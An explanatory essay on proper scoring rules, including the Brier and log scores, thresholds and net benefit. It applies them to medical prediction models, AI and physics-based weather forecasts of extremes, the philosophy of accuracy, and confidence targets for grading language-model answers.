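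As with the earthquake forecasts, a forecast of 0 can get a better Brier score than one that is too high. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives a similar example for medical models and recommends reporting a measure of clinical utility alongside the score.

The Brier score sometimes favours the more sensitive test even when unnecessary treatment is very harmful. Assel and colleagues give an example in which 70% of patients are ill. They compare a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity to one with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first has the better Brier score (0.109 against 0.121), but at a treatment threshold of 80% the second has the higher net benefit (0.44 against 0.39).

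These examples are constructed, but Assel and colleagues cite a real fertility study in which researchers selected models by Brier score and then recommended them to help doctors choose drug doses. They object to using the score to decide which model should guide treatment, though they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) extends the objection to the F score, a measure common in machine learning. The F score combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of cases found, usually with equal weight. In a cancer-detection example, the F score too was highest for a more specific test, while net benefit was highest for the most sensitive one.

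### Averaging only over plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues agree that the ordinary Brier score counts thresholds that no clinician would use, but they don't think this is a reason to abandon proper scores. Their reply starts from an identity:

net benefit at θ = prevalence − (average elementary score at θ)/(1 − θ).

For the sensitive test at a threshold θ of 5%, the average elementary score is 0.01 × 0.95 for misses plus 0.40 × 0.05 for false alarms, or 0.0295. Dividing this by 1 − θ (0.95) and subtracting the result from the prevalence (0.20) gives a net benefit of 0.169, as before. Prevalence and 1 − θ are the same for every model, so a decision curve and a Murphy diagram always agree about which model is better at a given threshold. Assel and colleagues compared an average over all thresholds with the values at three low ones.

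Averaging the elementary score over only the plausible thresholds solves this problem. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the averages are 0.059 for the sensitive test, 0.093 for the specific test, 0.100 for treating everyone and 0.175 for treating no one. The sensitive test ranks first, as it should in this clinical situation. Treating everyone has a higher net benefit than the specific test at 5%, but it ranks lower on average because it does worse at thresholds above about 12%.

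Averaging net benefit instead would change what the average means. Net benefit sets the gain from treating a sick patient at 1 for every threshold, while the elementary score does the same for the harm of leaving one untreated. Flores and colleagues use the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. The harm of missing a cancer is then the same for all of them and only the harm of treatment varies, which fits the elementary score. The choice matters little at low thresholds, since 1/(1 − θ) only rises from 1.05 to 1.25 between 5% and 20%.

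Clipping makes the restricted average easy to calculate. Let clip(x) be x moved to the nearest value between the limits a and b. Then

restricted Brier = [(y − clip(f))² − (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)]

restricted log = [ln(1 − |y − clip(y)|) − ln(1 − |y − clip(f)|)] / [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))].

The second term in the numerator of the Brier formula and the first term in the numerator of the log formula remove the constant that clipping would otherwise leave, so a perfect forecast scores 0. The denominator in each formula turns the total into an average. Flores and colleagues print the Brier formula without the 2, which doubles every score but doesn't change the rankings.

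Suppose the limits are 5% and 20%, and a model gives a patient a risk of 8%. If the patient has the disease, the restricted Brier score is

[(1 − 0.08)² − (1 − 0.20)²]/0.30 = 0.688.

If not, it is (0.08² − 0.05²)/0.30 = 0.013. The restricted log scores are 0.588 and 0.021.

### A model tuned for one decision

The restricted scores reverse a ranking in a comparison of breast-cancer models. Doctors can offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but guidelines differ on the threshold. An older standard set it at 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and some authors use 2%.

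Flores and colleagues tested four models on data from a US screening consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, a form of boosting, and one had an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

| Model | AUC | Brier | Log | Restricted log, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
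| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The tuned model has by far the worst Brier and log scores but the best restricted versions of both. Its restricted Brier score is 0.000545, against 0.000662 for each of the others. These two figures are totals over the restricted range, and dividing them by its width gives average elementary scores of about 0.020 for the tuned model and 0.025 for the rest. The difference is equivalent to about five untreated cancers per 1,000 women. Flores and colleagues report that the tuned model stays ahead under moderate changes to the limits, but its losses rise steeply at higher thresholds.

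The scores also suggest that the reversal happened largely because the standard models understated the risk and hardly ever recommended treatment. Brier scores of 0.0263 from models with so little discrimination imply that roughly 2.6% of the women had cancer. At that rate, treating no one would have given a restricted log score of about 0.0155, nearly the same as the three standard models. Treating everyone would have given about 0.0134, which is well over half of the tuned model's improvement on the standard models, though the tuned model still scores better.

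### What machine-learning papers report

Few machine-learning researchers evaluate models in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the measures used in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy appeared in 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was the most common measure, at 79%. Brier and log scores appeared in fewer than 15%. The researchers confirmed the main pattern with a stronger model and checked a few papers by hand.

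David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average of elementary scores over a range of thresholds, whereas accuracy uses one fixed threshold. Those thresholds are distributed like the model's own forecasts, so AUC may weight them differently for two models. If a model often forecasts 2%, AUC gives a lot of weight to a threshold of 2%, whether or not any users have that threshold.

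### How weather researchers measure value

Meteorologists have studied the costs of acting on forecasts since Ångström's 1922 article. Many recent studies use *relative economic value*, which *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* traces to Richardson in 2000. It is the share of the possible savings that a forecast delivers:

relative economic value = 1 − (forecaster's average elementary score)/(score of always stating the overall frequency).

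A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than knowing the overall frequency has a value of 0. Since the denominator is the same for all forecasters, this measure ranks them at each threshold in the same order as a Murphy diagram does.

Weather studies also use a severity threshold, which sets how severe an event must be to count. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, keeps it separate from the decision threshold. Its model produces an *ensemble*, a set of possible outcomes, and the probability of heavy rain is the share of members that reach a chosen rain rate. Suppose a flood manager sets the severity threshold at 20 mm an hour, and 10 of 50 members reach it. The forecast probability is then 0.2, and a manager with a decision threshold below 0.2 should act. Users with different decision thresholds can use the same forecast, but changing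 the severity threshold changes the event and usually its frequency.

*MW-Nowcast* also lets each user act at whichever forecast probability would have worked best. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) instead assumes that users act when the stated probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio, so miscalibration lowers the forecast's value. Its models had little or no value for rain and wind events at ratios below 0.01. Ensemble size may be part of the reason, since a 50-member ensemble can't give a probability between 0 and 0.02.

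Which of two AI forecasts is better can also depend on the decision threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single *deterministic* forecast, which gives one temperature and no probabilities. For unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, the ensemble had value at cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, while the deterministic forecast had value only from 0.06 to 0.56. The ensemble also had the higher peak value at every lead time. But from day 7, the ensemble's value shifted towards users with low ratios, while the deterministic forecast kept a small value for users with ratios above about 0.3.

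### AI and physics-based forecasts of record weather

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues concluded that physics-based models were better than AI models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. Two years earlier, Olivetti and Messori had found AI models slightly ahead for the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of score could explain the conflict. It compared HRES, the main physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. All four made deterministic forecasts for the same places and times in 2022.

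The order depended heavily on the score:

- HRES generally did best on squared error over only the occasions when a record was broken.
- Aurora generally did best at longer lead times, and HRES worst, on a squared error that focuses on values beyond the record but also counts false alarms.
- No model led throughout when the researchers first converted each model's forecasts into calibrated probabilities.

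The first of these scores rewards exaggeration, because it doesn't penalise a model that predicts a record every day for its false alarms. The second doesn't have this flaw, but it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is 2 degrees below the record and the temperature ends up 2 degrees above it, the loss is 4. If the forecast is 2 degrees above the record and the temperature ends up 2 degrees below it, the loss is 12. Biegert and colleagues caution that this ratio isn't based on how much harm misses and false alarms actually do.

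They also report how often the models missed records and raised false alarms. Treating each forecast of a record as a signal to act makes it possible to calculate the decision threshold at which the better model changes. The error counts are per 100 records that occurred, over all lead times:

| Record | HRES: misses, false alarms | Aurora: misses, false alarms | HRES better for thresholds below |
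|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47, 99 | 73, 11 | 0.23 |
| Cold | 49, 43 | 65, 10 | 0.33 |
| Wind | 62, 62 | 90, 6 | 0.33 |

A city should therefore follow HRES if opening cooling centres costs a tenth of the loss they would prevent, and Aurora if it costs half of that loss. The exact points where the better model changes would differ for a single lead time or region.

The AI models forecast records less often because their developers trained them on squared error, which teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of a record, that average is usually below the record, so the model doesn't forecast one. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which is sometimes extreme. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration.

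Raising the severity threshold affected the models' ranking much less than changing the score did. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated forecasts for 2020 and scored them on increasingly extreme weather, up to all-time records. The order of the models barely changed. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time. Because recalibration removes miscalibration, these results show how useful the forecasts could be to someone who corrects them rather than using them as issued.

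For extreme rain, the better model depended on how far ahead the forecast was. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) compared an AI model with a high-resolution physics-based one over 32 months. They treated the forecasts for neighbouring locations as a set of possible outcomes, which allows for rain forecast in slightly the wrong place. With neighbourhoods of nearly equal size, the physics-based model was better at predicting extreme rain only at short lead times.

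Ensembles can give a 30% chance of a record directly, which avoids much of the difficulty with deterministic forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time they considered. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports similar results for most variables and lead times. AI models are therefore unlikely to be generally weak on extremes, and Wessel and colleagues attribute many of the earlier results to comparing deterministic forecasts of different quantities.

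*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), however, found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than its AI ensemble at all lead times before statistical correction. Correction greatly reduced the gap, and the remaining differences were mostly significant only at short lead times.

### Costs, corrections and base rates

All these comparisons depend on a simple model of costs. Flores and colleagues assume that treatment costs the same whether or not the patient is ill, and that the harm of a missed case is the same at every threshold. Assel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of net benefit, which assumes that the benefits and harms of treatment don't vary much between patients except through their preferences. Surgery may be more dangerous for a frail patient than for a healthy one with the same risk of cancer, and if so, it would be wrong to use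 the same threshold for both.

Which model is better also depends on whether users correct the forecasts. Weather services can check thousands of past forecasts and adjust new ones, so how informative a model is may matter more to them than how well calibrated it is. A doctor who uses an online risk calculator usually has to use the number as given. For that doctor, the breast-cancer model that overstates risk may be better than one that understates it, although recalibrating both could change which is better.

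Finally, a ranking can change when the event becomes more or less common, even if the tests and the user's threshold stay the same. For the two lymph-node tests, the threshold at which the better test changes equals the prevalence of the disease. A surgeon with a threshold of 5% should choose the sensitive test when the prevalence is 20%. If the hospital began operating on patients with earlier cancers and the prevalence fell to 4%, the surgeon should switch to the specific test, because the sensitive one would now lead to 48 unnecessary operations per 100 patients to find about 4 cases.

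## Arguments about which rule to use when errors are costly

A surgeon with a known threshold can look up which lymph-node test is better at that threshold. Someone ranking AI forecasters for the public has to combine the losses of many people who act at different thresholds. Every proper score does this through its weight function, and the weight on each threshold should reflect how many users act there and how much each has at stake.

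### Where values come in

Both of those quantities are partly matters of fact. A weather service could survey growers to find out how many run their heaters at a 20% chance of frost, and how much blossom each would lose. Adding up the answers also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether a $1,000 loss counts the same for a smallholder as for a large company, and how to compare lost blossom with lost lives.

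Even if everything is in dollars, the stakes can reverse a ranking. The Brier score suits growers with equal possible losses and evenly spread protection costs. Suppose instead that protection costs every user $200, and the possible loss varies. A user's threshold θ is the cost divided by the possible loss, so the possible loss is 200/θ:

| Threshold | Possible loss | Stakes compared with θ = 0.5 |
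|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400 | 1 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | 5 |
| 0.01 | $20,000 | 50 |
| 0.001 | $200,000 | 500 |

If equally many users act at each threshold, the weight is now proportional to 1/θ. This is the beta-family rule with α = 0 and β = 1:

loss if the event happens = −ln f − (1 − f)

loss if it does not = f.

Ann and Bob, who said 0.02 and 0.20 when the true probability was 0.10, change places between these two groups of users. The table gives the average extra expense per user, compared with following the true probability:

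| Users | Ann (0.02) | Bob (0.20) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All could lose $1,000, and protection costs vary | $3.20 | $5.00 | Ann |
| All pay $200 for protection, and possible losses vary | $16.19 | $6.14 | Bob |

Both groups have the same spread of thresholds, so only the money at stake differs. Users might also cluster at some thresholds. If protection costs $200 and the possible losses are spread evenly in dollars, most users have low thresholds, and the weight is proportional to 1/θ³ down to the lowest threshold, which belongs to the user with the most to lose.

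The log score corresponds to a mixture of two groups. Its weight function can be split into

1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ).

The first term describes users for whom a false alarm always causes the same loss, and the second describes users for whom a miss always does. An evaluator whose users are all in the first group has a good reason to weight low thresholds heavily, but no reason to weight thresholds near 1 heavily.

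### Rare disasters

Suppose strengthening a dam would cost $1 million a year, and a failure would cost $500 million. The decision threshold is a 1/500, or 0.002, probability of failure a year. If the true probability is 0.005, leaving the dam alone costs $2.5 million a year on average, so strengthening it is the better choice. A forecast of 0.001 leads to the wrong decision, which costs an extra $1.5 million a year on average.

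The common rules differ greatly in how heavily they penalize this error. The second column below gives the share of each rule's total weight on thresholds under 1%. The last column gives the forecast that, for an event with a true probability of 0.5, would add the same expected loss as forecasting 0.001 instead of 0.005.

| Rule | Weight on thresholds below 1% | Equally bad forecast when the truth is 0.5 |
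|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.5% | 0.502 |
| Brier | 1% | 0.504 |
| Log, clipped to 0.001–0.999 | 17% | 0.545 |
| Weight of 1/θ, clipped to 0.001–0.999 | 33% | 0.566 |

Under the Brier score, understating a 0.5% chance of disaster by a factor of five, as 0.1%, is no worse than giving a fair coin a 50.4% chance of heads. That is reasonable if the stakes are the same at every decision threshold, but hard to defend for a forecaster whose main job is to warn of disasters.

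The 17% share under the log score depends on the clipping limits. It rises to 25% with limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999, and falls to zero with limits of 0.01 and 0.99. Whoever sets the limits therefore decides how much disasters count, even if they only meant to avoid infinite scores.

Choosing a rule that gives disasters more weight doesn't provide more evidence about them. If each dam has a true failure probability of 0.005 per year, a record of 200 dam-years has a 37% chance of containing no failures. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.001 scores at least as well as one who said 0.005 under every proper rule. With 1,000 dam-years, the chance of seeing no failures is under 1%.

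An evaluator can also score disaster questions separately, using a rule restricted to the relevant thresholds, as in the breast-cancer comparison. Good scores on hundreds of ordinary questions then can't offset a system's errors about disasters.

### What supporters of the log score argue

Supporters of the log score value its locality, meaning that only the probability given to the actual outcome affects the score. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven gives an example in which three colleagues forecast who will become president of their university, and Charlotte wins.

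| Forecaster | Ashley | Bertrand | Charlotte | Log | Brier (sum of squared errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Frank gets a better Brier score only because he divided the remaining 0.6 equally between the losers. Supporters of the log score ask why that should matter, since all three forecasters gave Charlotte the same chance.

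Douven replies that it depends on what the outcomes are. Suppose the three columns are instead the grades A, B and C, and a student gets a C. David now seems closest because he put most of his remaining probability on B, the neighbouring grade, but that doesn't improve either of his scores. Douven shows that weighting the squared errors by their distance from the correct grade makes the rule improper, and argues that whether this matters depends on what the scoring is for.

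For ordered outcomes like grades, though, evaluators don't need to give up propriety. They can use the ranked probability score, the discrete counterpart of CRPS, which is strictly proper and compares cumulative probabilities. It gives David 0.37, Frank 0.45 and Emma 0.61.

Locality is no reason to prefer one rule over another for yes-or-no questions, because every rule is local when there are only two outcomes. An argument based on likelihood does apply to them. A forecaster's log scores add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole record. The gap between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the quantity Bayesians use to update beliefs about rival hypotheses.

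The first of the two forecasters gave each of 100 events a probability of 0.80, the second gave each 0.99, and 90 of the events happened. Their average log scores differ by 0.108, so their totals differ by 10.8, which means the first forecaster gave the actual outcomes about 48,000 times the probability that the second did. Someone who started out certain that one of the two was right, and thought each equally likely to be, should now be almost certain that it's the first.

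Winkler argued in 1969 that only a logarithmic payoff can be used both to keep forecasters honest and to evaluate them afterwards. He said the two purposes conflict under other rules because the forecaster and the person who uses the forecast are in different situations.

But the likelihood ratio doesn't measure what many users need to know. It compares the hypothesis that every probability was 0.80 with the hypothesis that every probability was 0.99, and both are wrong, since the event happened 90% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.85 does better with the second forecaster, despite the ratio of 48,000 to 1.

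The log score also measures how fast a gambler's money grows if the gambler splits every stake according to the forecast. A log score 0.01 better than the market's means growth of about 1% per question. This measure suits someone who reinvests everything after each bet. A hospital or an insurer that makes many small, separate decisions usually cares more about its total losses, which the elementary scores measure.

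Another argument concerns forecasters who dislike risk. Bickel found that the log score is often the least affected of the three common rules when forecasters don't value each extra point equally. Suppose a forecaster is paid $1 minus the Brier loss and values money by its square root. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, the best report is about 0.74, because a lower report earns more if the event doesn't happen. If the payment is instead $6.91 minus the log loss, with a floor of 0.001 on the probabilities, the best report is about 0.78. Both payments fall to zero for the worst possible forecast. This argument is about eliciting honest reports and has little bearing on how to rank existing forecasts.

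Du adds that the log score can be interpreted directly in bits of information, and that the alternatives have no comparable interpretation. A one-bit advantage means a forecaster typically gave the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival did. Du's claim about the alternatives is too strong for yes-or-no events, because the Brier score has an exact interpretation in money for the growers described above. In practice, Du recommends only that evaluators always include the log score among the scores they report.

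### Boundedness and symmetry: the Brier score

The usual complaint about the log score is that one confident miss can outweigh any number of good forecasts. Suppose a cautious forecaster always gives a certain kind of event a probability of 0.05, and a confident one always gives it a lower probability. The confident forecaster scores slightly better each time the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does. The table shows how many non-events it takes to make up for one event:

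| Confident forecast | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 38 | 78 |
| 0.000001 | 39 | 211 |
| 0 | 39 | never |

Under the Brier score, the number never rises above 39, however extreme the forecast. This limit keeps a typing error or a misread question from ruining a good forecaster's score. But the Brier score also hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave a disaster a one-in-a-thousand chance from one who called it impossible.

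A more theoretical case for the Brier score comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proved that four properties together single out the quadratic score, apart from its scale and starting point. As Douven describes them, they are:

- The order in which the outcomes are listed doesn't affect the score.
- Adding an outcome with a probability of zero doesn't affect it either.
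- The score is strictly proper.
- Forecasting f when the truth is q is exactly as bad as forecasting q when the truth is f.

The log score fails the last condition. Forecasting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.10 adds 0.144 to the expected log loss, while the reverse error adds only 0.071. Under the Brier score, each error adds 0.0081.

For yes-or-no events, this kind of symmetry amounts to a claim that users' decision thresholds all deserve equal weight, though it sounds like simple fairness between rival theories. The extra loss from a wrong forecast is a sum over the thresholds between the forecast and the true probability, where each threshold contributes its weight times its distance from the true probability. Swapping the forecast and the true probability means measuring those distances from the other end of the interval. The total stays the same for every possible pair only if the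 weight balances at the middle of every interval, which requires equal weight on all thresholds.

Anyone who accepts Selten's fourth condition therefore accepts the Brier score's weights. Someone who thinks that missing a 10% risk of disaster is worse than overreacting to a 1% risk has a reason to reject the condition. Selten also objected that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between probabilities in some situations and not sensitive enough in others. This objection also depends on which differences matter to the evaluator.

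### Is accuracy valuable in itself?

Some philosophers would object to considering users at all. In accuracy-first epistemology, which James M. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew helped develop, accurate beliefs are good in themselves, whether or not anyone acts on them. Philosophers use scoring rules, which measure how far beliefs are from the truth, to argue for principles of rationality.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain. The two squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each would total 0.50 in both cases. The inconsistent beliefs are therefore certain to be less accurate than a consistent alternative, and Joyce argues that this is why probabilities should be consistent.

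The argument works only for certain measures of accuracy. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If inaccuracy is the sum of the absolute errors, someone who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total of 1, while someone who gives each colour 1/3 has a total of 4/3, so the absurd beliefs count as more accurate. Accuracy-first philosophers therefore need to exclude improper rules, and Levinstein doubts that the idea of closeness to the truth is enough to justify this. A practical account can easily explain the exclusion, because any average of users' losses is a proper score.

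The two sides also disagree about how to choose among the proper rules. According to Levinstein, the most popular view among accuracy-first philosophers is probably that one rule, usually the Brier score, is correct for everyone. Joyce leans towards letting people have their own epistemic values. Levinstein thinks any proper rule could be right for someone, depending on the decisions that person expects to face.

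This disagreement affects which evidence is worth gathering. Alice gives her baseball team an even chance of winning tonight, and she has two ways to learn more:

- She can look up who is pitching, which will change her probability to 0.75 or 0.25.
- She can try a source that has a 20% chance of telling her who won and otherwise tells her nothing.

Looking up the pitcher gives the better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), but trying the other source gives the better expected log score (0.555 against 0.562). On the practical account, the pitcher's name is more useful if her threshold is between about 0.31 and 0.69, and the other source is more useful otherwise. Someone who thinks accuracy is valuable in itself needs a different reason to prefer one source.

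Under the practical account, being right about a question has almost no value if no decision depends on it. This can be true of benchmark questions generated by a program, but a developer may still want to know whether a system gets them right, as a sign of its general ability. The theorem about decision costs also applies to that developer, because any proper score puts some weight on each threshold. But the developer has to base the weights on something other than users' losses.

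### Naming one loss in advance

The economist Andrew Patton argues that people who use forecasts, or who design the surveys that collect them, should announce the exact loss function they will use to score forecasts. Asking for a probability isn't enough, because that request is consistent with every strictly proper rule. A forecaster with limited time or data has to accept some errors to avoid others, and can choose sensibly only after learning which errors the loss function penalizes most.

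Ehm and colleagues call this "a very valid point" and think that evaluators who reward forecasters should always disclose the rule. They mention Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, as an example of good practice because it tells participants the scoring function before a contest begins.

Announcing the rule in advance also prevents the evaluator from choosing it after seeing the results. When two forecasters' Murphy curves cross, each forecaster wins under some strictly proper rule, so a developer can always find one that ranks its own system above such a rival. Propriety doesn't prevent this, because it limits what forecasters gain by misreporting, and the forecasts are already fixed when the developer picks the rule.

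The announcement has to cover more than the name of the rule to be effective. The choice of clipping limits changed the log-score ranking of Merkle and Steyvers's artificial forecasters, and the method of combining repeated forecasts changed the order of two models in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. The treatment of unusable answers can matter too.

If only one loss is named, developers may tune their models too narrowly to it. For example, the breast-cancer model was tuned to a 2% threshold, so its good results would be a poor guide for a clinic with a much higher threshold.

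Patton would have users or survey designers choose the scoring rule. Forecasters may know which errors their own systems tend to make, which is a good reason not to let them choose it. But users don't always bear the full cost of a mistake. If the dam's owner were liable for only $50 million of the $500 million in damage, the owner's threshold would be 0.02 instead of 0.002. At a true probability of 0.005, the owner would save money by doing nothing, while the people living below the dam bore most of the risk. A scoring rule based on the owner's stakes would leave out their losses, so an evaluator acting for the public should include them.

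### Confidence targets for language models

Similarly, a language model can answer a factual question or say that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a guess can raise the model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way.

They propose telling the model a *confidence target* t along with the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score for answering is

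q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9.

This way of grading amounts to an elementary score in which the event is "the model's answer is correct" and the action is giving the answer. Compared with answering only when correct, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and withholding a correct one loses 1. Multiplying both by 1 − t gives t and 1 − t, the losses for a false alarm and a miss at a threshold of t. The average grade equals the net benefit that doctors use, with the share of questions the model could answer correctly in place of the prevalence of disease. That share differs between models, so the grade also rewards knowledge.

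Suppose two models would each get 70 out of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. A bold model answers every question. A cautious one answers 50, of which 47 are right, and says it doesn't know the rest. If neither changes its behaviour when the target changes, their total grades are:

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 47 |
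| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 20 |

The bold model is well ahead on ordinary accuracy, which is the case t = 0. The order changes at a target of about 0.46.

In a post about the research, OpenAI advises graders to "penalize confident errors more than you penalize uncertainty." How much more depends on the choice of t, which the advice leaves open. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and doesn't penalize abstaining, which is equivalent to setting t at 0.5. This suits someone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, which is unlikely to be true for a pharmacist checking a dose.

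Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They think it matters more that the instructions state the confidence target, even if it is somewhat arbitrary or random. A model that knows the target can adjust to it, so one model could be the best at every target. If the target is hidden, a model must choose one level of caution, and no imperfect model will suit everyone.

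Until recently, it was unclear whether one model could learn to adjust in this way. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier failure in which a model abstained about equally often whatever target it received, and traced it largely to the step in GRPO training that divides rewards by their standard deviation. Most groups of answers to the same question contained only one or two different rewards, and when there are two, the division cancels the size of the penalty. The model then gets almost no information about how much worse a mistake is at a target of 0.9 than at 0.5.

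After removing that step, they trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with targets drawn mostly at random from 0 to 0.9. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the instructions, although 81% is still below the 90% that the highest target called for.

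Training on random targets still requires a choice of how much weight to give each target. He et al. multiply all the rewards at a target p by (1 − p)^b, which changes how much the target counts but not when the model should answer. In terms of elementary scores, the weight on p is (1 − p)^(b − 1). With b = 1, all targets count equally, as thresholds do in the Brier score. With b = 0, a target of 0.9 counts ten times as much as a target near 0. They increased b gradually from 0 to 1 because this made training more effective and more stable, so the weights weren't based on an estimate of users' losses.

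### When the users are unknown

Ehm and colleagues list several situations in which nobody can specify one loss function to use. A national weather centre serves many different groups, and a company may keep its costs confidential. Researchers may be developing a general method or want to understand how forecasters behave. For these cases, Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams, which let users who know their own thresholds look up which forecaster is better for them.

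But a diagram with crossing curves doesn't identify a winner, and a leaderboard has to sort forecasters by a single number. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for forecasts whose users are unknown. It is based on a user's *regret*, which is the loss from following the forecasts minus the loss from always forecasting the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret under any proper rule whose scores stay within a fixed range.

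They prove that optimizing forecasts for one rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for everyone. The overconfident rain forecaster from the discussion of calibration had a better Brier score than someone who always said 0.3, but some users would still lose money by following the forecasts. One such user can pay $700 for protection against a $1,000 loss. Following the forecasts over the 100 days means buying protection on 40 days and suffering 6 losses, which costs $34,000 in total. Never buying protection means suffering all 30 losses, which costs $30,000.

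On a Murphy diagram, this user's regret is the height of the forecaster's curve above the tent, the curve for always stating the overall frequency. This forecaster's curve is above the tent at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, and the gap is largest just below 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the U-calibration error is never more than twice the regret under the worst "V-shaped" rule. V-shaped rules are the elementary scores, apart from scale and constants that depend only on the outcome, so the largest gap on the diagram, once rescaled, gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of two.

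Well-calibrated forecasts guarantee that every user's average regret shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Calibration isn't necessary for this, and it is hard to achieve quickly if outcomes can follow any pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error grows only with the square root of the number of questions, so with 100 times as many questions, the total rises about tenfold and the average per question falls to about a tenth. No method can guarantee that calibration error will grow that slowly.

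U-calibration works better as a safeguard than as a way to rank forecasters. A forecaster who always states the overall frequency has no regret, even though those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. The definition also excludes the log score, whose penalties have no limit. And because it keeps every rule within the same range, a user who could lose $500 million counts no more than one who could lose $500.
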